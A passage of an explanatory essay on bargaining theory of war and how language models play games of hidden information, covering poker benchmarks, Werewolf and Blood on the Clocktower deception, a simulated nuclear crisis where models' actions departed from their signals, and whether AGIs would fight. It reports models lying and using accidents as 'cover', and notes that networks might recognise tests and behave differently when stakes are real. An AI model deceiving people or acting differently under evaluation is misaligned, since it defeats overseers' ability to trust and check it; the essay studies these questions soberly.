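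Germany, rather than Britain, may have been the uncertain side. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, so Hitler had reason to expect it to do the same over Poland. Powell accepts that this fits the summer and autumn of 1939, but he finds it much harder to explain Germany's air offensive and invasion plans of 1940 this way, since Britain had shown by then that it would fight. He does not reject private information as a cause of war. In his view, uncertainty explains why Britain made concessions for so long, and a commitment problem may explain why it stopped.

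Powell also describes how the cost of deterrence can lead to war, even without secrets or a shift in power. A state has to pay for its forces every year to deter an attack, and fighting once to remove the threat may cost less in the long run.

### Misperception

Fearon assumes that leaders reason correctly from what they know, but many historians doubt that real leaders do. Blainey blamed wars on moods that make both sides too optimistic. Such optimism could also help explain the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, because many Russians held the Japanese army in contempt. The historian Ian Nish suggests that Japanese secrecy may have encouraged this contempt, which would make it partly a result of hidden information, but prejudice alone could have produced it.

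Fearon provides some of the best evidence against his own account of hidden strength. If hidden strength often caused wars, leaders should become less confident of winning whenever a rival unexpectedly refuses to back down, because the refusal suggests the rival is stronger than they thought. He knew of no clear case in which diplomatic records show a leader reasoning this way, although leaders very often revise their view of a rival's resolve. He concluded that limits on leaders' reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than private information does. He defended the rational model as a standard of comparison, because historians can tell how much a leader's errors contributed to a war only if they know what a leader without those errors would have done.

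## How current AI models play when they can bluff and conceal

Obscuro and Ataraxos were each designed to play one game. A general-purpose language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini learns mostly from text, and can play poker, lie about its role in a party game or act as head of government in an imaginary crisis. People have tested models at all three. Poker gives the most precise results, because testers can compare the models with a near-perfect opponent.

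### Poker against a near-equilibrium program

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each language model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium. Both players started every hand with 20,000 chips and alternated between the two forced opening bets, a small blind of 50 chips and a big blind of 100. The models received a written record of the hand so far and replied with an action and a sentence or two of reasoning. They had no calculator or other tools.

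The researchers measured results in big blinds won or lost per 100 hands. On this scale a strong professional wins about 5. Luck can easily hide a difference of that size over 5,000 hands, so they used a correction called AIVAT, which works as follows for GPT-5.4:

1. In chips, GPT-5.4 finished 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands ahead.
2. GTO Wizard AI's strategy is known, so the method can replace the hand the program actually held with an average over all the hands it could have held. This reduces the result to 5.5.
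3. GPT-5.4 was dealt good cards, worth 9.6.
4. The program randomizes, and its random choices happened to favour GPT-5.4 by another 13.8.
5. Subtracting both leaves a loss of 17.8.

The correction cuts the standard deviation to about a third, so a tenth as many hands give the same precision.

| Player | Chips won per 100 hands, in big blinds | After correcting for luck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −26.3 | −16.0 |
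| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.9 | −20.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.4 | −30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 without reasoning | −54.9 | −57.5 |
| Folds whenever possible | −63.1 | −64.6 |
| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 |
| Acts at random | −301.7 | −284.9 |

GPT-4 lost 136.2, more than twice what it would have lost by folding every hand. Over two years and nine months, OpenAI's models improved from that loss to GPT-5.3's loss of 16. The order of the top three means little because the standard deviations of their corrected scores are between 3 and 4.4.

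Provost and colleagues stress that even the best model is far behind their program, GTO Wizard AI. But GTO Wizard AI also beat Slumbot, the specialized program that won the last computer poker championship in 2018, by 19.4 in 2022. Unless GTO Wizard AI has improved a lot since then, a general-purpose model now does about as well against this kind of opponent as a champion program from eight years ago.

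Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as the same suit, which makes a hand look stronger than it is. GPT-4 once described a board with three fives as five of a kind.

### One hand at a time

The models are also weak at concealing their hands. Provost and colleagues found that the models seem to look for the best action with the hand they hold, without considering what they would have done with other hands. When GPT-5.3 posted the big blind and faced a raise, it reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who noticed this would know that a reraise meant a very strong hand and could fold.

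In the High/Low game, a player who considers only the current card will never find the benefit of bluffing with Low, because that benefit comes from the calls the bluff attracts when player 1 holds High. Such a player also tends to reach the same answer every time. In Provost and colleagues' charts of opening moves, the models mix much less than GTO Wizard AI does.

The prompt may have contributed to this. The researchers told each model that its sole objective was to maximize its expected winnings against a program that approximates an equilibrium. A player gains nothing by randomizing against such an opponent, so a model that always made the same choice between two equally good actions was following its instructions. The same model might randomize more if it were told that the opponent would adapt to its habits.

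The test also could not detect the harm that predictable play does. Provost and colleagues distinguish *expected-value mistakes*, which are actions that lose money even against an equilibrium player, from *frequency mistakes*, which are actions that belong in the equilibrium but that the player takes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors every mistake is a frequency mistake, since someone who always plays rock still breaks even against a random opponent. GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponent, so it does not exploit frequency mistakes, and the scores reflect only expected-value mistakes.

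To measure both, researchers use exploitability. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) defines it for a set of strategies π and n players as

e(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [max u_i(π_i′, π_−i) − u_i(π)]

The bracket is what player i could gain by switching to the best reply π_i′ while everyone else's strategies, π_−i, stay the same. Suppose player 1 in the High/Low game never bluffs and player 2 plays the equilibrium strategy. Player 1 still averages 1/3 of a chip per hand and could gain nothing by changing strategy, but player 2 could gain 1/3 by always folding. The exploitability is the average of these two gains, (0 + 1/3)/2, or 1/6. A test like that of Provost and colleagues would still have given this player 1 a perfect score.

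The formula requires an exact best reply, and no-limit hold'em is far too large for anyone to compute one. But the match results set a minimum for how much a best reply would win. An opponent who knew GPT-5.3's strategy could at least copy GTO Wizard AI and win about 16 big blinds per 100 hands. They could probably win much more by targeting GPT-5.3's habits, though nobody has measured how much more.

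The researchers work for GTO Wizard, which sells poker training, so they have a commercial reason to show their program far ahead of the competition. Anyone can request access and run the same test, which gives some protection against bias, but the program is proprietary.

### Later models and other tables

Newer models have narrowed the gap. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), a page of collected benchmark scores, lists results from May 2026. Its unit is unclear, but its older entries match those of Provost and colleagues if its 160 for GPT-5.3 means a loss of 16.0. On that reading, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. With an aid called PokerSkill, their losses fell to 5.7 and 8.7. A rule-based version of PokerSkill without a language model lost 13.2, so GPT-5.5 and the aid did much better together than either did alone. These figures are second-hand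 and deserve some caution. In mid-2026, GTO Wizard still claimed on its *AI Poker Leaderboard* that no major language model had beaten its program.

Other tests have the models play against each other. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and GPT-5.2 got the highest rating. In *Poker Arena*, seven models played 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 sessions, about twice as many as expected if all seven models were equally good. But it ranked only fifth on the average of nine skill scores, which covered abilities such as choosing the right bet size. Letting the models keep notes between sessions helped some and hurt others.

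The two rankings can differ because a player wins chips from its opponents' particular mistakes. A model that pressures timid opponents into folding will do well in a league full of them, but could do badly against one that calls or raises. The league results therefore show which current models beat which others, but give little evidence of how well any of them would do against an opponent that set out to exploit it.

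### Chess and Werewolf

Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle run Game Arena, where AI models play games against each other. It began with chess in 2025, and *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) announced in February 2026 that it was adding poker and Werewolf. In Werewolf, players only talk and vote, and a team of villagers has to find the werewolves hidden among them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf at the time. The announcement has no poker ranking because it came two days before the poker final.

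The same two models may have led both lists because skill at chess carries over to games with hidden information, or only because they were newer and stronger than most of the field. Google made both models and was also involved in the platform and the announcement. A ranking doesn't measure how well the leaders play in absolute terms. Researchers can test that in chess by playing a model against Stockfish, and in poker by playing it against GTO Wizard AI, but Werewolf has no near-perfect player to compare against.

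According to Kelly, the Gemini models could spot when a player's votes did not match that player's public claims, and used this to win over their teammates. Signalling theory describes this kind of inference, since a vote commits a player in a way that talk does not.

### A team that sacrifices its own player

Blood on the Clocktower is a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Each player belongs to a good or an evil team and has a secret role with its own power. The evil players, one of whom is the Demon, know each other, while the good players know only their own roles. Every day all the players vote on whom to execute, and every night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon before it kills them off.

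The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran 386 games in which every player on the good team was a copy of one model and every player on the evil team was a copy of another. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports that the best player was GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It rated about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Under the Elo formula, a 430-point lead means an expected score of 92%.

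In one game Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The deception went as follows:

1. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role whose power gives clues about who is evil.
2. One of the Demon's teammates was the Baron, whose power works even if he is dead. In a private message he offered himself as a victim, calling himself "expendable".
3. The Demon publicly accused the Baron, and the good players executed him.
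4. A good player with the role of Undertaker, who can learn the true role of an executed player, confirmed that the dead man had been the Baron.
5. The good players concluded that the Demon's information was real. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table and killed the others one by one until evil won.

The good players took the liar's accusation against the Baron as evidence of honesty, because an evil player would not normally give up a teammate. But losing the Baron hardly hurt the evil team, since his ability had already taken effect.

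The more often evil teams use this trick, the less the good players should have trusted the Demon. Suppose a player who claims to be the Investigator is honest half the time, and an honest one exposes an evil player half the time. If only one liar in 20 sacrifices a teammate, a confirmed accusation raises the chance that the player is honest to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.025), or 91%. If half of all liars do it, the chance stays at 50%, so the accusation gives no reason to trust the player more. Like a bluff with a Low card, the trick works only while it is rare enough for opponents to believe it.

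In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. The good players had correctly identified the Demon, but one of the Demon's teammates could take over the role if the Demon died. She joined the calls for the execution and argued that if the game continued afterwards, the player who claimed to be the Saint must be lying and should be executed next. He really was the Saint, a good player whose execution would make evil win immediately, and he agreed. She knew the game would continue because she would become the Demon, but the others had not thought of this and accepted her false explanation in advance.

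Patel chose these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do, not how often they do it. The ratings come from one person's test, which cost him about $20,000. They also combine two skills, lying on the evil team and catching liars on the good one. Clocktower Radio, another leaderboard for the same game, reports the two separately. In a May 2026 version, Kimi K2.6 won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro won 88% as good and 58% as evil.

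The top two models on that leaderboard had played 34 and 26 matches, and their ratings had margins of error of about 100 points either way. If Patel's ratings are about as precise, the true gap between Astra and Opus 4.6 is between 280 and 580 points. Astra's expected score against Opus 4.6 would then be 83% to 97%, making it clearly stronger even at the low end.

### A nuclear crisis with signals and actions

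*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) let models choose whether to lie in a simulated nuclear crisis, whereas players in Clocktower have to lie to win. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, 329 turns in all, as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, both sides went through the same steps without seeing what the other was doing:

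1. Assess the situation, the opponent's credibility and their own judgement.
2. Predict the opponent's next action.
3. Issue a public *signal*, a declaration of what they intend to do.
4. Choose a private *action*, which may differ from the signal, and explain the choice.

The options formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave the models only verbal descriptions of the steps, but for the analysis he assigned each one a number from −95 to 1,000, with 450 for the first use of a nuclear weapon. Territory shifted towards the side that had escalated further, and a lead of five points won the game.

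Payne counted a signal as honest if the action came within 50 points of it.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Predictions within 50 points | Average error of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 59% | 97 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 66% | 85 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 51% | 149 points |

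Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. Between 200 and 500 points, 70% of its actions went further than it had signaled, and above 500 points, 60% did. Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust when the stakes are low and betraying it later.

The scale partly explains this pattern. The conventional options all lie between 3 and 100, so a model that announced sanctions (20) and then launched air strikes (60) counted as honest. Higher on the scale, neighbouring steps are mostly at least 100 points apart, so going one step further than announced counted as a broken signal. Sorting turns by the action taken adds to the effect, because many of the most aggressive actions will be ones that went beyond the announcement. Claude may still have behaved as Payne describes, but these percentages exaggerate the contrast.

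The accuracy of the predictions is also hard to judge, because Payne reports no comparison with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last move. A model that always predicted "major conventional operations" would come within 50 points of most conventional moves.

GPT-5.2's predictions underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points on average, while Gemini's overestimated it by 55 points. Claude's predictions were nearly unbiased.

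### When restraint ends at the deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit. GPT-5.2 lost all four it played against other models. It generally held back, and its opponents learned that they could pressure it. In the other 12 games, the model that held more territory at a fixed deadline won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a fixed deadline, sometimes by escalating suddenly near the end.

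GPT-5.2's opponents did not anticipate its escalation. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory and had noted that GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat. Claude expected a nuclear test or something similar, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won.

This resembles the best plan in the first of Aumann and Maschler's games, which is to save the secret for the last round. But GPT-5.2 may not have planned its surprise, since a player who became desperate at the deadline would behave the same way. Explaining one late nuclear strike, it wrote that it was behind, that there were no later turns and that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

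The deadline may not be the cause. The games with deadlines also had different stories, including one in which the enemy was preparing a nuclear first strike and one in which it meant to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

### Was the deception spontaneous?

Payne concludes that the models "spontaneously attempt deception". Nobody instructed them to mislead each other, but the study's design strongly suggested it. On every turn, the models had to give a signal and an action separately. They also saw a record of the opponent's past signals, each marked as matched or broken, and had to judge how honest the opponent was. One country's leader was described as cunning and unpredictable.

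The signals were also a poor way to deceive anyone. Each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action it accompanied, so a false signal could damage a reputation or create confusion but could not hide that action.

One of Payne's main examples fails for another reason. In the game about the overthrown government, GPT-5.2 signalled 725, a campaign of several nuclear strikes, and then chose 725. The simulation accidentally raised this to 1,000, all-out nuclear war, which is the action in the records. If Payne calculated the match rates from the same records, some of the broken signals are accidents too.

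The models' private notes are better evidence. After one accidental escalation, Claude noted that the opponent did not know it was an accident and that this "may actually provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear threat. Gemini described its reputation for unpredictability as a tool. These notes show that the models can reason about what an opponent does not know and use that ignorance. The experiment cannot show whether they would mislead an opponent in a task that did not offer them the opportunity on every turn.

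### Accidents and threats

The simulation included accidents by design. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, which included threats and alerts, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts raised the possibility. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the human tendency to explain others' actions by their character rather than their circumstances, and warns that in a real crisis it could start a spiral of escalation that neither side wanted.

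The danger is real, but the models' reasoning was not necessarily faulty. Between 200 and 500 points, Claude went beyond its signals 70% of the time, and accidents can explain at most 15 percentage points of that. Someone who saw Claude do more than it had announced would usually be right to think it was deliberate. Admitting an accident might not have helped much, because a side that had escalated on purpose would also have reason to claim one. As with B's claim to be tough in the demand example, the other side could not tell from the claim alone whether it was true.

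Opponents usually did not back down after a threat. The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. After nuclear use, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time according to the main results and 14% of the time (4 of 28 cases) according to an appendix. Payne does not report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so it is hard to tell how much effect the threats had.

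Payne also reports that credible threats sped up escalation, contrary to the usual view that they deter. The evidence comes from the three games in which a model played itself.

| Game | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

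Claude's game fits the claim, but neither side in GPT-5.2's game went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the pair with the least credibility escalated fastest. Three games are too few to settle the matter.

The scoring may explain the escalation better than credibility does. Baliga and Sjöström found that aggression encourages aggression when conflict does little damage and striking first brings a large advantage. In these games, the side that escalated further took territory, and deaths did not affect the result. Threats against cities gained their full value only after someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The models also read in their briefings that backing down would bring disaster. These conditions make it less surprising that 95% of the games included nuclear strikes and that no model made even a symbolic concession.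 The results lack a comparison with human players under the same rules.

All three models are also old by now. The version of Claude dates from May 2025, and judging by play in Clocktower, models' strategic ability has changed a great deal since then.

### Hiding a fact and hiding a pattern

Language models can evidently keep a secret in conversation, but their play in poker gives away their hands. To pass as the Investigator in Clocktower, a model needs a story that fits everything the other players have heard, and it can read the whole conversation. To hide a poker hand, it has to act in a way that would also make sense with other hands, which don't appear in the record it reads. Of the models mentioned here, only Claude Opus 4.6 appears in both the Clocktower and GTO Wizard poker results, so part of the difference may be that the best Clocktower players are newer models.

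Models often infer correctly what an opponent has done but misjudge how the opponent might exploit that record. Claude correctly observed that GPT-5.2 had been bluffing, and the good players in Clocktower correctly learned that the Baron was evil. In both cases, the models treated the evidence as a fact about the opponent's character or role, but a clever opponent could have produced it on purpose or changed its behaviour when that became useful. Bayes' rule gives the right answer only if the player has a good estimate of how often a liar would produce the same evidence.

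*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) directly tests randomizing, which neither the crisis nor Clocktower measures. It uses a version of matching pennies in which the players' prizes differ. Suppose player 1 wins 4 if both coins show heads, 1 if both show tails and nothing otherwise, while player 2 wins 1 whenever the coins differ. Player 1 should still show heads half the time, so that player 2 does equally well with heads or tails. Player 2 should show heads only one time in five, so that player 1 averages 0.8 with either side. A player's own prizes should therefore affect only how often the opponent shows each side.

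People find this hard and favor the side with the larger prize. The language models also responded to their own payoffs, in some cases choosing each side about as often as the human subjects did. In the example, if player 1 showed heads 70% of the time, their average payoff would fall from 0.8 to 0.3 once player 2 noticed and always showed tails.

The study also gave models the probabilities and asked them to choose accordingly, which tests whether they can follow a mixed strategy without having to work one out. Following one is the easier problem to fix, because a model could output its probabilities and leave the draw to a random number generator. It would still have to work out the probabilities, and the poker results suggest that models rarely reason in those terms.

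Predictability may also be a greater weakness for a model than for a person. The study notes that in laboratory games, a group's choices overall often come close to equilibrium even though individuals stray from it, so someone who meets a stranger from the group has little to exploit. But copies of one model share the same habits, and an opponent with access to the model can learn them by playing it thousands of times in private before the real game.

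## Whether advanced AI systems would fight over hidden information

In Fearon's account, hidden strength can lead to war because a leader can neither see what a rival has nor trust what it says. Very capable AI systems might escape this problem. A rival could copy a piece of software, inspect it and run it in a test, which nobody can do with a head of government. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, examines this case for optimism. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do most kinds of work that people do. The argument has five steps:

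1. War destroys something of value, so both sides would prefer a settlement that reflects the war's expected result.
2. Two very capable systems would agree on their chances of winning.
3. Each could prove to the other how strong it is and what it wants.
4. Each would choose to do so.
5. They would settle on the expected result, and each would keep to the settlement.

If any step fails, war becomes possible again.

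### Agreeing on the odds

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, doubts the second step. He considers AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity, have goals that conflict with ours and can reason strategically. He adapts Fearon's bargaining model so that war destroys a fraction d of the stake. If side A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to side B.

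Now suppose that the sides disagree. A puts its own chance of winning at p_A, and B puts its own at p_B. They can find a deal only if

(p_A + p_B)(1 − d) ≤ 1

If war destroys 20% of what is at stake, the two sides can still make a deal as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125%. A deal is possible if each side thinks it has a 60% chance, but not if each thinks it has 65%. If war destroys only 5%, the limit is about 105%, so even mild overconfidence on both sides would rule out a deal.

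Goldstein argues that the odds of victory in a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to estimate. Nobody knows how to turn an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. The fighting might be over computer networks rather than territory, and there would be no earlier wars of that kind to learn from. AI systems also behave unpredictably in situations unlike those they were trained on. Goldstein also gives reasons why the two sides might reach different estimates, even if they found the odds equally hard to judge. Humans and AI systems may analyse evidence in very different ways, and many people would not take an AI opponent seriously.

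These arguments concern conflict between humans and AI systems. Two AI systems might find it easier to agree, particularly if they had a common origin. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that systems derived from the same underlying model may be better at reasoning about one another. But A cannot work out how many drones B has hidden just by being more intelligent. The paper also points out that bargaining fails under hidden information because of the sides' incentives, so more capable AI would not automatically solve the problem. The second step therefore depends on the third and fourth.

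### When silence gives a secret away

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately found a reason to expect parties to disclose private information. If parties can freely prove their strength, others will read silence as a sign of weakness, so almost every party has a reason to disclose, a process economists call *unravelling*.

Suppose A and B dispute a stake worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, and only B knows which. B can prove its chance at no cost but cannot fake the proof. If B proves its chance, they settle on the expected result, so a B with a 50% chance gets 50. If B stays silent, A offers the average expected result for the types of B that it expects to stay silent.

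| Types that stay silent | A's offer to a silent B | What the strongest of them could get with proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 30 | 50 |
| 10% to 40% | 25 | 40 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 30 |
| 10% and 20% | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 10 |

The strongest type of B does better by proving its strength, so it leaves the silent group. That lowers the average strength of those left, which gives the next strongest type a reason to leave as well. In the end only the weakest type has nothing to gain from proof, so A can identify it by its silence, and nobody fights. If B could not prove its strength, A would offer 30, and a B with a 50% chance of winning would fight, since war is worth 40 to it.

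### What stops unravelling

The strongest type in this example gains from proving its strength because the settlement gives it more than war would. In the earlier example, where A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, a low-cost B gets 35 whether it proves its cost or fights, so it is indifferent between offering proof and withholding it. This leaves two equilibria. In one, the low-cost B proves its cost and there is peace. In the other, it offers no proof, A demands 95, and war follows half the time.

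*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines games in which a side that reveals everything gets only what it could have had by walking away. The set of possible results is almost the same as if someone had chosen in advance what the other side would learn. Full disclosure is only one of these results, and in some of the others, the side with the secret does worse than if it had no evidence to show.

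A could break the tie in the demand example by promising to ask for 60 instead of 65 from any B that proves its cost is low. B would gain 5, and A's average would rise from 72.5 to 77.5 because there would be no war. But once A had seen the proof, it would prefer to ask for 65, so this works only if B can rely on the promise.

Even if B would benefit from proving its strength, A may not know whether B has any proof. Suppose that in the five-type example, B has no means of proof half the time. This gives ten equally likely cases, five with proof and five without. The types with chances of 30%, 40% and 50% still show their proof if they have it. The other seven cases average 25.7, so A offers that amount to a B that shows no proof. A B with a 40% or 50% chance and no proof would rather fight. War therefore breaks out in two cases out of ten, although in both B would have proved its strength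 if it could.

A side can also choose which evidence to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can then run others in private and reveal only the results it likes. The receiver does not know how many extra experiments the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about that number, and the sender would be tempted to pick favourable results, the sender cannot persuade as well as if it could run only the public experiment.

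The paper is general economic theory, but the same problem would arise with weapons tests. Suppose a strong B's missile works three times in four and a weak B's works once in four. If A starts with even odds, one success in a single test raises the chance that B is strong to 75%. If B secretly ran five tests and showed only a success, the chance should be about 57%, because a weak B would get at least one success in five tests 76% of the time. An honest B that ran only one test would then have trouble raising A's estimate to 75%.

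Some secrets lose their value once revealed. Suppose B can break into A's military network through a flaw that A has not noticed. B could best prove this by showing A the flaw, but A would then fix it and B would lose its advantage.

Some secrets can't be disclosed without also exposing a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which inspectors who check a country's military strength also learn where it is vulnerable. For illustration, suppose B's weak point is equally likely to be in either of two places. If A launched a sneak attack on the right place, A would gain 10 and B would lose 25. If A attacked the wrong place, A would lose 15. A would lose 2.5 on average by guessing, so it leaves B alone. If a strong B, with a 50% chance of winning a war, let the inspectors in, it would get a settlement of 50 but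 then lose 25 to the sneak attack, leaving it with 25. War is worth 40 to B, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. DiGiovanni and Clifton report that if A thinks a strong B is unlikely enough, war with a strong B is the only equilibrium result, even though B could have disclosed everything.

B would avoid this problem if it could prove its strength without showing where its weak point is. Clifton notes that the unravelling argument would then work, but that it may be hard to limit what an inspection reveals.

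### Programs that read each other

Software might be able to make promises that the other side can check, which human rivals cannot do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) shows how this could work in the prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

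If the players choose directly, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Each player could instead submit a computer program that can read the other program's text and chooses for them. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program defects, so player 1 gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is what Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. It works because a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read, a double role that Tennenholtz traces to von Neumann's early work on computers. The players meet only once, so their cooperation does not depend on fear of later revenge.

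He also proves a more general result. In any game, a player's *threat point* is the highest payoff they can guarantee themselves when all the other players try to minimize it. In the table above, it is 1. Any set of strategies, including mixed ones, that gives every player at least their threat point is the result of some program equilibrium.

Because so many equilibria are possible, players who can make binding promises still need to agree on which promises to make. In one equilibrium, player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects half the time, so player 1 averages 3.5 and player 2 averages 1.5. Another reverses the roles. If player 1 submits the program for the first equilibrium and player 2 submits the program for the second, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

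The exact-match rule is also fragile, since even an extra space in one of the files would lead both sides to defect. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move. If this probability is 5%, two such programs run through about 20 nested simulations on average before one cooperates without simulating. The others copy that move, so both players cooperate. Against a program that always defects, the proposed program cooperates only 5% of the time, so the defector averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, well below the 3 from mutual cooperation.

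Two differently written programs can therefore cooperate, as long as each responds well to the other, but this approach allows a narrower range of agreements. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* extends the range well beyond what Oesterheld's program allows, but proves that programs that simulate each other cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless they have access to the same random numbers.

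### Showing a secret on conditions

Tennenholtz's players have nothing to hide except their choices. DiGiovanni and Clifton add private information and let each side make disclosure conditional. Their method has four steps:

1. Each side learns its own secret and submits a commitment device, such as a program, without first seeing the other's.
2. Each device checks whether the other side has submitted the device that the agreement calls for.
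3. If so, it discloses its own side's secret and carries out the agreed action.
4. If not, it reveals nothing to the side that deviated and acts to hold down that side's payoff.

In the sneak attack example, B's device would reveal B's strength and weak point only if A's device were bound to split the stake equally and not attack. Each side would then get 50 instead of the 40 it could expect from war. The commitment has to be binding because A could gain another 10 by attacking once it knew the weak point. Step 4 matters too, because a side that deviated might escape punishment if it had learned the other side's secret.

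DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium if every type of every player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. This includes every such outcome that wastes nothing. If players can't verify each other's secrets, an agreement must also give no type a reason to pretend to be another, which can make waste unavoidable. In the demand example, a high-cost B would pretend to have a low cost, but verified disclosure prevents this.

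The theorem shows that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the two sides would reach it, because their programs could still be mismatched. The model assumes a common prior, proofs that nobody can forge and devices that nobody can override. DiGiovanni and Clifton present it as an upper limit on cooperation and say that the necessary abilities are "inaccessible to current systems".

Clifton describes another way to use the same idea. Each system could copy itself, let the two copies inspect each other, and have them send back only what the originals need to reach a bargain. Both sides would need to trust the computer running the copies, because whoever controlled it could read both sets of secrets.

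### Why readable code need not reveal aims

Oesterheld's program is short enough for a person to see what it will do. A neural network also has source code, but most of it describes how to multiply and add long lists of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called *weights*, and none of them is labelled as an aim. Goldstein argues that a system's plans emerge from training without any designer writing them, so people have little insight into how it will pursue its goals.

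A rival with the full file could still check whether two networks were exact copies without understanding either, and the exact-match program needs only that check. But rival states or companies would probably use different networks. Even identical networks could be working under different instructions, so the comparison would have to include those too.

The rival could also run the network in thousands of imaginary crises to see how it behaves, but could easily miss a rare failure. If the network would break an agreement in one situation out of 1,000, then 500 randomly chosen tests would have about a 61% chance of finding no violation. Tests reveal even less if the network can recognize them and behaves differently when the stakes are real.

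Researchers are trying to read a network's aims more directly from its internal workings, and Goldstein recommends more investment in this as a way to prevent war. Better methods would help with the third step of the optimistic argument, but A might still show B one network and use another. Clifton adds that a complex system's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that nobody could discover it without computationally demanding simulations.

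Handing over the weights would also reveal a great deal about A's system. B could use the system for its own purposes or search it for inputs that make it fail, much as the inspectors in the sneak attack example learn where to strike. The risk to A grows as B gets better at reading the network.

### Conflicts that proof would not prevent

Clifton's essay, part of a series with Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, builds on Fearon's explanations to sort the causes of conflict between rational systems.

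| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Private information that a side cannot or will not disclose | A makes a large demand because it wrongly expects B to give way | Proof of strength and resolve |
| Inability to commit to peace | A rising power cannot promise to be moderate later | Binding agreements |
| A stake that the sides can neither divide nor allocate by lot | A holy site | A lottery whose loser has to accept the result |
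| Miscoordination | Both sides commit themselves to demands that cannot all be met | A shared way of choosing a settlement |
| Aims that favour conflict | One side wants the other to suffer | Different aims |

Clifton believes his full list is complete apart from a few implausible cases, but he supports this only with an informal argument. The list also applies only to systems that maximize their expected payoff. A system that reasons badly could start a war for other reasons.

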